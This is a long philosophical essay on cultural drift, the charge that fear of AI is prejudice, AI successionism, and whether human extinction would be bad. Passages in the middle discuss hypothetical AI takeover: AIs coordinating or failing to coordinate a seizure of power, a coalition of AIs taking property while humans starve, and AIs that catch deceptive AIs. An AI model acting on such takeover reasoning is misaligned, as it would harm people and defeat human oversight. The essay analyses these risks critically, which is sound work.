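A population's values can change without anybody changing their mind or wanting the population to change. Suppose that half of a population grows by 3% a year and the other half by 2%, because the first half cares more about having children. If the children keep their parents' values, the first group will outnumber the second by about 130 to 1 after five hundred years.

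Hanson thinks something like this could happen quite soon. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world but stayed high in some closed religious communities, so groups such as the Amish could make up a large share of the future population. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* objects that the Amish may change if they become numerous, and that a lot can happen in fifty or a hundred years. This is a good objection, and it applies to more than the Amish, because selection needs parents to pass on their values fairly faithfully. The more easily human cultures change, the less reliably selection will favour any particular set of values.

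Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes a debate between Hanson and Grace in which Hanson said his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be "adaptive to their circumstances". That may well be true, but it is not much comfort, because values can be well adapted to their circumstances and still be ones we would hate.

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" describes how badly human evolution could go. In one scenario, uploaded minds can copy themselves and compete for resources. Art, jokes, love affairs and idle conversation take time, but at present they may bring enough benefit to make up for it, partly because they show other people how healthy and talented we are. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, these activities might no longer help them compete, and minds that worked all day would leave more copies than minds that enjoyed themselves.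 In another scenario, uploaded minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient standard modules, until the economy is thriving and nobody in it has any experiences. Each replacement makes sense for the mind that makes it, because a mind that refuses will lose to its competitors.

These are possibilities rather than forecasts, and they require uploading, but the basic problem is much older than computers. Bostrom argued that in some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed what competition rewards, so that those who lead good lives don't lose out. That would take unusual global agreement or a single authority. *The Future of Darwinism* quotes him as thinking it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form such an authority. It could stop the competition, but it could also impose dreadful values, and no competitor would be left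 to displace it.

### What would the ancient Greeks say?

Robin Hanson expects our descendants' values to be very different from ours even without AI, and he takes this as a reason to worry less about AI in particular. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he did not think AI was likely to destroy much more value than other possible futures would. He also suspects that people who fear strange machines more than strange descendants are biased.

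He supports the conclusion with an example from history. The ancient Greeks might well have been horrified by us, but we are glad they did not manage to make future generations resemble them, so perhaps we should not try to do so either.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that our being glad proves very little. Almost anyone will be glad of the process that gave them their values instead of somebody else's. If we left the world to beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered, but we would not take that as evidence that we had done well.

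Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, if they learned the facts and thought carefully, would be content to have left us with values so unlike their own. Aristotle, for example, believed that some people were slaves by nature. On one traditional view, he would agree that this was wrong if we explained why. If so, preventing later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

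We can't run this test, and Aristotle might have been hard to persuade, since he argues in the *Politics* against people who already thought slavery unnatural. But it is still the right sort of test, because it judges the change by the standards of the people whose values were replaced, after they have had a chance to improve those values. Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how shocked the Greeks would be after thinking it over.

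This leaves Hanson with a dilemma. If values change because people reason better, earlier generations would approve of the change if they understood it, and they have lost nothing they cared about on reflection. But Hanson denies that reasoning has played much of a role. If the change is drift, and the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful thought, then following their example would lead us to a future that would horrify us after careful thought. Carlsmith asks why that would be good. On his view, a person who cares about the future and expects human values to drift somewhere worthless has a reason to steer human change as well, but no reason to stop worrying about AI.

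The dilemma needs a small adjustment, because a change in values can turn out well even when reasoning played no part in it. Many Canadians may have become more accepting of homosexuality because someone they knew came out, and their grandparents might still have approved of the change on reflection. Other changes hardly matter. Grace told Hanson that she was happy for her taste in food to change, as long as she still got to eat food she liked. So drift needs steering only when it threatens something people would still care about after thinking it through. We can't learn from surveys how much drift is of this kind, because they record the answers people give, not the ones they would give on reflection.

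Steering can leave room for moral progress beyond today's opinions, and Carlsmith would allow any that we would endorse on reflection. He also rejects Hanson's suggestion that shaping future people amounts to brainwashing them. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

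The practical objections to steering are stronger. Hanson believes that people would have voted against most of the changes we now call progress if they had foreseen them, and he thinks the public more or less did this to nuclear power. Voters act on their first reactions rather than on the views they would reach after long reflection. C. S. Lewis raised a different worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), arguing that a generation able to decide what its descendants would be like would gain power over them and leave them weaker. In a later essay, Carlsmith still finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible, but he shares some of the discomfort about controlling other people's values.

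Hanson has since become much more worried about drift. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) wrote that our rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". In another essay, which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes at length, he says that he now sees his own culture as broken and feels betrayed by it. His main fear is that drift will produce cultures that can't sustain themselves, not that our descendants will thrive with values we would hate. But he no longer thinks we should simply learn to live with drift, and he has begun looking for ways to fix it.

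## Is the fear a bias, and is the acceptance one too?

Before Hanson began to fear cultural drift, he had a psychological explanation for why other people fear the future. In 2023 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that in four decades among futurists and their audiences he had noticed that most people are vaguely hopeful about the distant future but become deeply uncomfortable once somebody describes it in plausible detail. They usually calm down by telling themselves that it is only science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder, because anyone could now talk to a machine and imagine many more like it filling important roles.

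If Hanson is right, alarm about AI is largely an ordinary fear of change mixed with suspicion of beings unlike us, and people would feel much the same about any strange future they saw clearly. He worries that voters who see big changes coming will keep blocking them until progress ends.

### Reactions to *The Age of Em*

Hanson's example is his own book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he imagines an economy of uploaded minds, or "ems". Wages there fall close to subsistence, and ordinary humans have only a marginal role.

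The published reactions are more mixed than his account suggests. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson reviewed about ten early reviews, most of them favourable. The harshest, by the physicist Richard Jones, objected that the forecasts were hard to believe, not that they were frightening. Scott Alexander recommended the book but saw little moral value in the world it describes, though it is full of happy, complex creatures. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he wrote that even the cover gave him a sense of "sublimity mixed with unease".

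Reviewers who choose to read a book about brain emulation are not typical, so their reactions don't refute Hanson's impression of ordinary audiences. But it is only an impression, because he doesn't report how many people changed their minds or what they thought before they heard the details.

The economist Bryan Caplan had a simpler explanation for readers' fear. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he complained that Hanson describes the future in lurid language and then wonders why people find it scary. He also wrote for Econlib (2016) that Hanson's attempts to calm readers "consistently backfire", citing a passage about near-subsistence wages. Most people in history have lived on such wages, so a reader who dislikes the idea is not reacting to its novelty.

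It is also unclear which reaction is biased. Hanson himself says that people stay hopeful because they don't believe the future will be so different, and recoil when they start to believe it. We usually trust people's judgement more when they know what they are judging. But detail can also mislead, because readers know their own world from the inside and the new one only from a summary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, expected attitudes to soften as a world of ems arrived, much as younger people accept losses of privacy that horrify their elders. It added that this doesn't settle whether we want such a world.

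### The charge of "othering"

Hanson calls the attitude "othering", by which he means marking out a group as dangerously different in order to unite against it. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributes it partly to prejudice against the very idea of a metal mind and partly to fear of change, which grows when people know little about what is coming. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

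1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, or to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do any of this.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

Carlsmith says the second premise is "where the action is". If AIs are more dangerous than future humans, it is sensible to fear them more. Even if the premise is true, it does not quite follow that the fear is a prejudice, because people can be wrong about a danger without being prejudiced, as a swimmer might overestimate the risk of sharks after seeing too many films about them.

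The premise compares AIs with future humans, so Hanson can defend it by making the humans look worse. His premises about cultural change partly do this, but they concern what our descendants will value, not whether they will kill anyone. A commenter on his blog pointed out that "all humans die" seems an important difference between the two futures. Hanson asks how sure we are that fast-changing human descendants would spare earlier generations. Nobody can be certain, but greater fear of AIs is justified if they are more likely than our descendants to kill us, and human children have mostly not killed their parents.

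Hanson's other defence is that AIs will be safer than people expect. Companies will compete to sell AIs that behave well, test them closely and pay when they fail. The AIs will have to think roughly like humans to fill jobs designed for humans. He also argues that laws and social disapproval do more than kindness to stop people from robbing one another. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't. In a passage Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Hanson hopes that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the new world, safe because the ems depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan thought this argument was much weaker than it looked.

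The comparison with retirees leaves out that they are safe partly because workers expect to be old one day. No AI will become human, but an AI might expect newer AIs to make it obsolete, and so it might want to keep a rule that protects the obsolete. Hanson similarly says that anyone who starts a violent seizure of property should worry about being the target of the next one.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not argued enough for either part of this defence. Training AIs to fit into the human economy need not give them human values, just as an employee can fit in at a company without sharing any of its goals. Hanson also assumes that the law will still protect us when AIs hold most of the hard power. He concedes that a coalition of AIs and their allies could seize everything, and that most humans might then be killed or starve, but replies that such revolutions are possible with or without AI.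 That is true, but his reply works only if they are about equally likely in both cases.

Carlsmith also doubts that the charge of prejudice fits the people Hanson has in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, does not mind that AIs are made of silicon and would generally care about the welfare of any that were happy or suffering. Some differences also justify fear. If your neighbour likes murdering people, you should be frightened when he gets power. Carlsmith admits that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for dangerous ones, but he notes that even campaigns against racism usually appeal to something people share, such as a common humanity. Everyone has to explain why we may own a laptop but not a slave, which means saying how the two differ. So Hanson has to show that the differences between people and AIs don't matter, not just that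 people treat AIs as different.

Power alone might be enough to justify fear. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith briefly argues that advanced AIs would be like a second intelligent species, more powerful than ours, and that this is scary. He suggests that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He admits that the argument is far from conclusive, since powerful beings may be kind. But this fear does not depend on the AIs being unlike us, since chimpanzees have plenty to fear from humans even though we are their close relatives.

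There is some evidence that disputes about extinction depend on claims like the second premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones to find where they conflicted. On existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, another 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

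Guests on one podcast chose to make these arguments, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why. Prejudice could still make a frightening forecast seem more plausible than it is. But even then, showing that the forecast is wrong would require arguments about AI.

### Would the machines be on the same side?

One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed part of Hanson's complaint, which is that people who fear an unfamiliar group tend to imagine its members all want the same thing. Clever people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might be just as divided, with humans and AIs on both sides of any conflict.

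This would make a takeover much harder. An AI planning one would have to tell other AIs, and any of them might expose the plan. An AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving people would have no obvious reason to join merely because the plotters were also AIs.

Another reader replied that this assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. If they aren't, the result could still be "functionally the same for us", even if they never form a united front. Britain and France fought each other in North America, but the people who already lived there still lost most of their land. Some Native nations did well by playing one empire off against the other, but only while both empires needed allies.

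So rivalry among AIs protects us only if some powerful AIs care what happens to us or need something we have. The comparison with clever people may also be too reassuring, because thousands of copies of one AI system could have far more in common than thousands of clever people do. Even so, the same training does not guarantee that the copies would cooperate.

A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* thinks that a powerful, well-coordinated agent with no concern for human welfare would plausibly try to take control, but that the outcome is hard to predict if the agent is less coordinated or has some concern for humans. The commenter also considers the view that AIs would compromise with humans because war is wasteful. That is a reason to hope for a settlement, but humans might not get much from one, since settlements tend to reflect what each side could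 win by fighting.

### What the experiments measured

If Hanson is right about the psychology, people should object to some machines for being strange, not only for being dangerous. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, found some support for this. They asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from drafting emails to deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each person considered 12 of these and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each of the 12 was, from 1 to 7.

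The researchers averaged the answers for each item and estimated how much each description contributed, holding the other four constant. The table gives the estimated fall in acceptability, in points, if the share of people ticking a description rose from 0% to 100%.

| Kind of item | "Risky" | "Unnatural" |
|---|---|---|
| Personal uses of AI | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| Uses by organisations | 1.64 | 2.62 |
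| Ways of treating AI itself | 2.01 | 2.74 |

Descriptions of an item as "unnatural" and as "risky" had a correlation of only 0.18, so people weren't using the two words to mean the same thing. Risk and benefit together explained 69.6% of the variation in acceptability, while all five descriptions explained 91.4%. But people may have called things unnatural because they already disliked them. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the descriptions given by people who accepted an item with those given by people who rejected it. The five descriptions still explained 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before.

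People with more experience of AI also tended to find it more acceptable, with a modest correlation of 0.22. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity makes people suspicious, but it could equally mean that people use AI because they already approve of it. It is also a little hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that ChatGPT frightened people, unless using a chatbot affects people differently from imagining a world full of them.

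The survey did not ask about replacing humanity. The item with the most obvious potential for mass death, letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, was rated the least acceptable of the 100, at 1.31. Some 94% of people called it risky and 62% called it unnatural. Someone who gives both answers may be prejudiced against machines and also right about the danger.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that come closer to isolating a dislike of machines as such. In the first, participants saw the same photograph of a person, but some were told it showed an advanced robot. On a ten-point scale, expected comfort averaged 7.01 for the person and 5.67 for the supposed robot. In another, participants read about a robot shop assistant that nobody could tell from a human. They gave it 1.72 out of 10 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy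 and a soul, compared with 7.01 for a human assistant.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities to favour their own species. Favouritism may well be part of the reason, but the way the robots were described may be another. The description called them indistinguishable from humans "in every way", but the details it gave were about how they look, move, talk and work. A participant could believe all of that and still reasonably doubt that the robots feel anything.

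Another of their experiments bears more directly on fear. They showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and asked them to write down why the argument was probably true. They then asked them about a humanoid robot called Erica. Those who had heard that robots could be conscious were more worried that robots blur the line between humans and machines (5.06 out of 10, against 4.08). Psychologists call this worry a threat to human distinctiveness, and earlier studies had linked it to lower support for robotics research.

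But the same people were also more comfortable with the idea of Erica working in a shop (5.11 compared with 3.88). This does not fit well with the simplest version of Hanson's charge, that people fear AIs because they are different. Here people worried about the boundary because the robot seemed more like them, yet on the whole they preferred a robot that did. Their ratings of the threat to human safety barely changed (4.21 and 4.33). Discomfort about what makes humans special can therefore rise without a similar rise in fear of harm, so evidence of that discomfort does not show that people fear harm.

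Hanson has also said that the best single explanation of disagreement about AI is that people differ in how much they "other" AIs. A further experiment gives this some support. Two days before the main survey, participants rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that robots will always count for less morally than humans. The 65% who agreed most viewed a shop with a robot assistant less favourably than one with a human assistant, while the rest showed no clear difference. But people may have reasons for thinking that robots count for less, and calling the attitude speciesism does not show that those reasons are bad.

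Shop assistants are very different from successors, and none of these experiments can show how much of the fear of replacement is partiality. To find out, researchers would have to describe futures with the same chance of violence and the same values, and vary only whether machines or altered humans inherit them. Any difference in fear would then have little to do with danger.

### The comforts of accepting replacement

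People may also be biased in favour of machines. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues described humanlike robots being destroyed in dangerous work. Participants then became less willing to believe that the robots could understand they were being harmed, and less concerned about them. The researchers attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. Earlier studies found that people who eat meat play down the minds of animals for the same reason.

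Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, uses cognitive dissonance to explain why some people welcome being replaced. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in 2025, he argues that ideas can spread because they relieve a tension that many people feel, whether or not they are true. He lists five sources of tension around AI:

- Many people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they want to see themselves as heroes rather than villains.
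- Better machines may make human skill and achievement matter less, which is sad even if nobody dies.
- Thinking about a catastrophe is painful, so people have a reason to play it down or find a happier way to describe it.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Technology has usually made life better, and this experience clashes with warnings about AI.

Successionism relieves all of these. If replacement is good and inevitable, the builders are heroes, they are on the winning side, and there is no catastrophe to dread. Kulveit thinks the view draws on ideas people already hold, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and Moravec's picture of machines as our children.

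This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements, such as a survey of AI developers or a test of whether people feel better after they adopt the view. He also admits that people more commonly relieve the tension in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. So the theory explains why a worried developer would look for a comforting belief, but not why a few settle on such an extreme one.

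Kulveit makes one testable claim, that the tension grows the closer people are to the development of advanced AI. If that is what drives successionism, developers who think AI is dangerous should hold the view more often than equally worried people who work on something else. Some individuals don't fit the pattern. Bernal was writing in 1929, when there was no advanced AI for him to feel guilty about building. De Garis did work on such machines, but he expected a war, which can't have comforted him much. One commenter who defended succession said they did not work in AI. Another doubted that successionists feel any fear or sadness, saying that they assume progress is good and never seriously consider the downsides.

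Caplan had suggested a different explanation, that people accept extinction because it is abstract. In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), he reported how Hanson rated several possible futures. Hanson gave a 5 to reaching the age of ems with a decent chance of going further, and lowered that only to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand how he reconciled this "near-horror" with his "far-optimism".

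Hanson regards ems as far more human than other AIs, so his rating may reflect his view of who counts rather than a failure of imagination. Even so, a tenth of a point is a very small deduction for the loss of every biological human.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about beliefs in doom. Another commenter wondered whether they themselves found it comfortable to be nearly certain of disaster, because further bad news would hurt less and they wouldn't have to feel that everything depended on whether they succeeded.

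Another objection was that you could undermine almost any belief by pointing to the comfort it brings and ignoring the reasons for it. Kulveit answered that many ideas, such as stopping at red lights, spread because they are useful, but successionism has no such use. He also thinks questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find impressive arguments for almost anything. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about successionism, whether they support or oppose it.

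If a motive would lead people to believe something whether or not it was true, their belief is poor evidence for it. So neither a developer's cheerfulness about succession nor a shopper's unease about robots should persuade anyone that succession is good or bad. But we still have to answer their arguments, because people with a motive can be right. An insurance salesman benefits when you worry about fires, but he can still be right about the risk.

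Kulveit accepts this. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his arguments against it separately, in an appendix. One of them concerns legitimacy. Caplan shows that someone can reject human extinction without fearing it. He wrote that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind, but that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened.

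## Would human extinction be bad if nothing came after us?

When Caplan said that the end of mankind would be the worst thing that had ever happened, he may only have been thinking of the killing. A war that spared a few people would involve almost as much killing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered whether the end of the species is bad beyond the deaths it involves. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and asked whether the death of the 99% or the death of the last 1% makes the greater difference. He thought most people would say the 99%, which experiments have since confirmed, and that they would be badly wrong.

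If only deaths mattered, most people would be right that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. About eight billion people are alive, so killing 99% of them means 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest means another 80 million. Parfit disagreed because of how much time is left. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, he wrote, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to 0.43 seconds.) Eighty million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history. The comparison assumes that they would manage it, because if they died out instead, the 99% war would also end in extinction,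 just more slowly.

### Why the last 1% might matter most

Parfit noted that two very different groups would agree with him. One group, classical utilitarians, who hold a version of the total view, would count the happy lives that extinction prevents. If a recovered humanity had 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than today, and lasted the full billion years, 10^17 people would be born, or about twelve million for each person who died in the 99% war.

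The planet could support people for another billion years, but humanity may not last that long. If some other disaster had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing extinction, people could expect to last about another thousand years. Extinction now would then prevent about 100 billion lives, which is still a dozen times the death toll of the 99% war. If the yearly chance were one in fifty, extinction would prevent only about five billion lives, fewer than the war would kill, and most people's answer would look better than Parfit's. The total view supports Parfit strongly only if humanity has a decent chance of lasting and most future lives would be good.

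The other group values science, art and progress towards a just world far more than the sum of happiness. They would mind extinction because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. Parfit's favourite example was his own subject, ethics. He said that many people had studied it systematically and without religion only since about 1960, so most of the progress might still be to come. This argument requires far fewer future people than the utilitarian one, but it gives no reason to prolong a humanity that has stopped achieving anything.

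### The trouble with adding up happy lives

Parfit did not accept the total view, because it leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If more well-being is always better, then for any population of people with wonderful lives, some vastly larger population would be better even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Rejecting the total view is not enough, because Parfit showed that quite modest beliefs cause problems too. We can imagine two groups of, say, a billion people who live so far apart that neither knows the other exists.

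| Outcome | Well-being of each person in group 1 | Well-being of each person in group 2 | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | nobody exists | 100 |
| A+ | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 160 |

A+ only adds people who have worthwhile lives and harm nobody, so it is hard to believe A+ is worse than A. Changing A+ into B takes less from each member of group 1 than it gives each member of group 2, so B seems better than A+. It follows that B is not worse than A, although most of us would have said it was. Anyone who thinks the extra people make A+ *better* than A, as the total view implies, must also say B is better than A. Repeating the argument with larger and larger populations then leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

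Parfit looked for a principle, which he called Theory X, that would avoid such results, but he admitted that he had not found it. One candidate limits how much value extra people can add in any one period, so a longer history can add much more value than a more crowded planet. Parfit rejected it because it puts no limit on how bad suffering can be. A large enough population would count as terrible even if only a tiny share suffered and everyone else had a wonderful life. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Da Silva quotes in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015), advised readers to take anything anyone writes on this topic "with a large grain of salt".

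Owen Clifton (2025), in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, raises a related objection. A dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, for instance because many more people live in it. So total happiness can't explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not.

These are serious problems for the total view, but they weaken Parfit's claim about extinction less. In the Repugnant Conclusion, a larger population makes up for a lower quality of life, whereas extinction might prevent lives as good as ours or better. Denying that this would be any loss requires a stronger claim, such as that an extra good life adds nothing to the value of the world.

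### Does an extra happy life count for anything?

Narveson's view was roughly that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people. On a person-affecting view like this, the deaths of 99% of people are about ninety-nine times as bad as the deaths of the last 1%, and the billion years without people afterwards harm no one.

Such a view also excuses many other choices. Parfit imagined a society that chooses a risky energy policy, which causes a catastrophe that kills many people centuries later. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living despite ending early, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit was sure that there must be a moral objection to the policy, but he could not explain what it was. He remarked that it would be better to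 conceal the problem from the people who decide whether to use more nuclear energy.

It is also hard to be neutral about extra people without contradicting oneself. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses an objection by the philosopher John Broome, which a small example can illustrate:

- In world X, Ann has a well-being of 10 and Ben never exists.
- In world Y, Ann still has 10 and Ben has 5.
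- In world Z, Ann has 9 and Ben has 8.

If adding Ben is neutral, Y is exactly as good as X. Z is better than Y because Ben gains more than Ann loses, so Z must also be better than X. But Z differs from X only in adding Ben, which is supposed to be neutral, and in making Ann worse off, so Z should be worse than X.

One way out is to say that Y is neither better nor worse than X, nor exactly as good. But Y is worse than Z, so if Z were worse than X, Y would be too. Z therefore can't be worse than X, which means that Ben's existence has cancelled out Ann's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". In the case of extinction, it would mean that a policy that made everyone alive poorer might not be worse overall if it also led to a thousand more generations. Those generations would then affect the verdict, even though their existence was supposed not to count.

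### A generation that decides to be the last

These views differ most clearly on a case in which nobody dies early. Suppose that everyone freely decides to have no children and lives a good life. Machines keep the hospitals running as the population shrinks, and the last person dies peacefully at a hundred and ten. "Everyone" includes those who were babies at the start, so people must keep making the same choice for about forty-five years, until the youngest are too old to have children.

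On the total view, peaceful, voluntary extinction is a catastrophe, and almost exactly as bad as a war that kills everybody. If extinction prevents 10^17 good lives, the eight billion deaths in the war add less than a ten-millionth to the loss. That is hard to believe, and defenders of the total view will probably want to add that killing is wrong for reasons besides its results. But they still have to say that the peaceful extinction is a disaster. Parfit's second group would also call it a disaster, since science and art end with the last generation. On a person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong, because the people who exist got what they wanted.

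Many people will be unhappy with both verdicts. They may doubt that a contented generation of childless people has done anything terrible, yet feel that something important has ended. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that in that case others will outlive them. Several philosophers have tried to explain why that matters without counting happy lives.

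### How much we rely on people after us

In his lectures published as *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler, who doesn't believe in life after death, uses "the afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He uses two scenarios to show how much we depend on this. In the first, you live out a normal life but know that a disaster will end all human life thirty days after your death. In the second, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile, so everyone alive lives out their life and no one is born after them.

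Scheffler predicts that either prospect would cause us "profound dismay". In the infertility scenario, nobody dies early, so this dismay could not be grief for ourselves or for anyone we love. He concludes that, in some ways, the future existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

Few people would see the point of beginning a forty-year search for a cure for cancer if there would soon be no patients. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists other activities that Scheffler thinks we would value less, including political activism, building institutions and protecting the environment. He thinks even art, philosophy, food and sex might be affected. In the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes the predicted effect as "a general draining of meaning from our lives".

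In a reply printed with Samuel Scheffler's lectures, Harry Frankfurt objected that much of what we enjoy, such as music and friendship, does not depend on anyone living after us. That seems right about pleasures like dinner with friends. Scheffler is most convincing about projects with distant goals, but even there his evidence is a thought experiment, not a study of people who believed the end was near. People might also find other projects that meant as much to them.

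If Scheffler is right, the childless generation may not be able to live such good lives. But choosing to be the last generation is different from having no choice, just as retiring is different from losing your job. People who no longer want anything that depends on later generations might be quite content. So his argument explains why extinction would be bad for people like us, who want such things, but not why it would be bad for people who don't. The argument still applies to people who never learn that extinction is coming. If everyone died tonight without warning, nobody would feel dismay, but the cancer researcher's work would still have failed to achieve its purpose.

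### Keeping humanity going for its own sake

Frick offers a reason that does not depend on what the last generation wants. He proposes that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for the happiness it contains. As far as we know, no other species can argue about right and wrong, write music, do science or remember its own history.

Frick also draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's point that valuing something doesn't always mean wanting as much of it as possible. Someone who values friendship is loyal to her friends, but she doesn't try to maximise the number of friendships in the world. Similarly, Frick thinks the right way to value humanity is to sustain it.

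This avoids some of the total view's oddest results. We need not fill the Earth with people, because a modest population can sustain humanity as well as a huge one. Frick can also say that the childless generation is letting something precious die, even if it wrongs nobody. Any failing would belong to the whole generation. It doesn't follow that any particular woman ought to have a child, since she may have good reasons not to and other people can keep the species going.

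Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that views like Frick's inevitably face conflicts between the value of humanity and the welfare of future people, and can't plausibly resolve them. Suppose humanity could survive another ten thousand years only if everybody in that time led a wretched life. If humanity's value matters more, we should condemn billions of people to misery for the sake of the species. If welfare matters more, we need to know whether it always does, and if so, what difference humanity's value makes. Fanciullo concludes that we should appeal only to the welfare of future lives, although he grants that this seems less plausible at first.

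Frick could reply that most values conflict with others, as liberty often does with safety, and that such conflict doesn't make either value worthless. But he would still have to say how much misery is worth accepting to keep the species going.

It is also unclear what has this value because, as *‘Humanity’* observes, most people don't use the word "humanity" to mean just all living humans. If the species itself matters, only humans can continue it, but if the reasoning and the music matter, other beings might be able to continue them.

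### Whom would extinction wrong?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why causing extinction could be wrong. Extinction would prevent millions of people from ever living, and it would end rational life and civilisation. It might also bring pain or death to existing people, or cause them psychological trauma.

She judges these reasons by contractualism, Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. People can object to a principle only because of how it would affect them or someone else, so the loss of civilisation doesn't count in itself. People who never exist can't object, so the only remaining reasons are the pain, the deaths and the trauma.

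By this test, the childless generation does nothing wrong as long as everyone really is content. The youngest would have the strongest complaint, because they would grow old in an emptying world after their elders had started the decline. The dismay Scheffler predicts could also count as a trauma, so a contractualist can take it seriously without giving weight to people who will never exist.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick by disputing the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. If such people do have claims, the childless generation may be wronging an enormous number of them. But it is hard to see how we could satisfy those claims, since nearly all possible people would never exist however many children we had.

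Even if Finneron-Burns is right, she has shown only when causing extinction would be wrong, not when extinction would be bad. Parfit points out that when an earthquake kills thousands of people, nobody has acted wrongly, but the result is still bad. So someone could accept her whole argument and still think a peaceful, voluntary end to humanity would be a great loss.

### If humanity has to end, does it matter when?

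Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever we do. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and people who moved elsewhere would not outlast the stars. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it doesn't matter, from an impersonal point of view, when this happens. We can only choose between sooner and later, so people who prefer later have to explain why it is better. If they say that more generations are better than fewer, they seem to rely on the disputed idea that adding people is good. Lenman also rejects the idea that humanity has a grand story to complete.

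He doesn't conclude that nobody should care. People reasonably want others to come after them who will remember them and value their work, which is partly why they want children. But these are personal reasons, and they can be outweighed. If we expected our children's lives to be dreadful, wanting successors would not be a good enough reason to have them.

We might also think that postponing extinction only passes a burden to a later generation. Some generation has to be the last, with fewer and fewer people to look after the old and nobody to finish what it started. If the population is larger by then, more people will bear that burden. But a later generation might also be richer and better prepared, so this doesn't clearly favour earlier extinction.

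The obvious reply to Lenman is that we think it is better to die at eighty than at eight, even though everyone dies. He could answer that the extra years are good for the person who lives them, whereas humanity is not a person and does not benefit from another thousand years.

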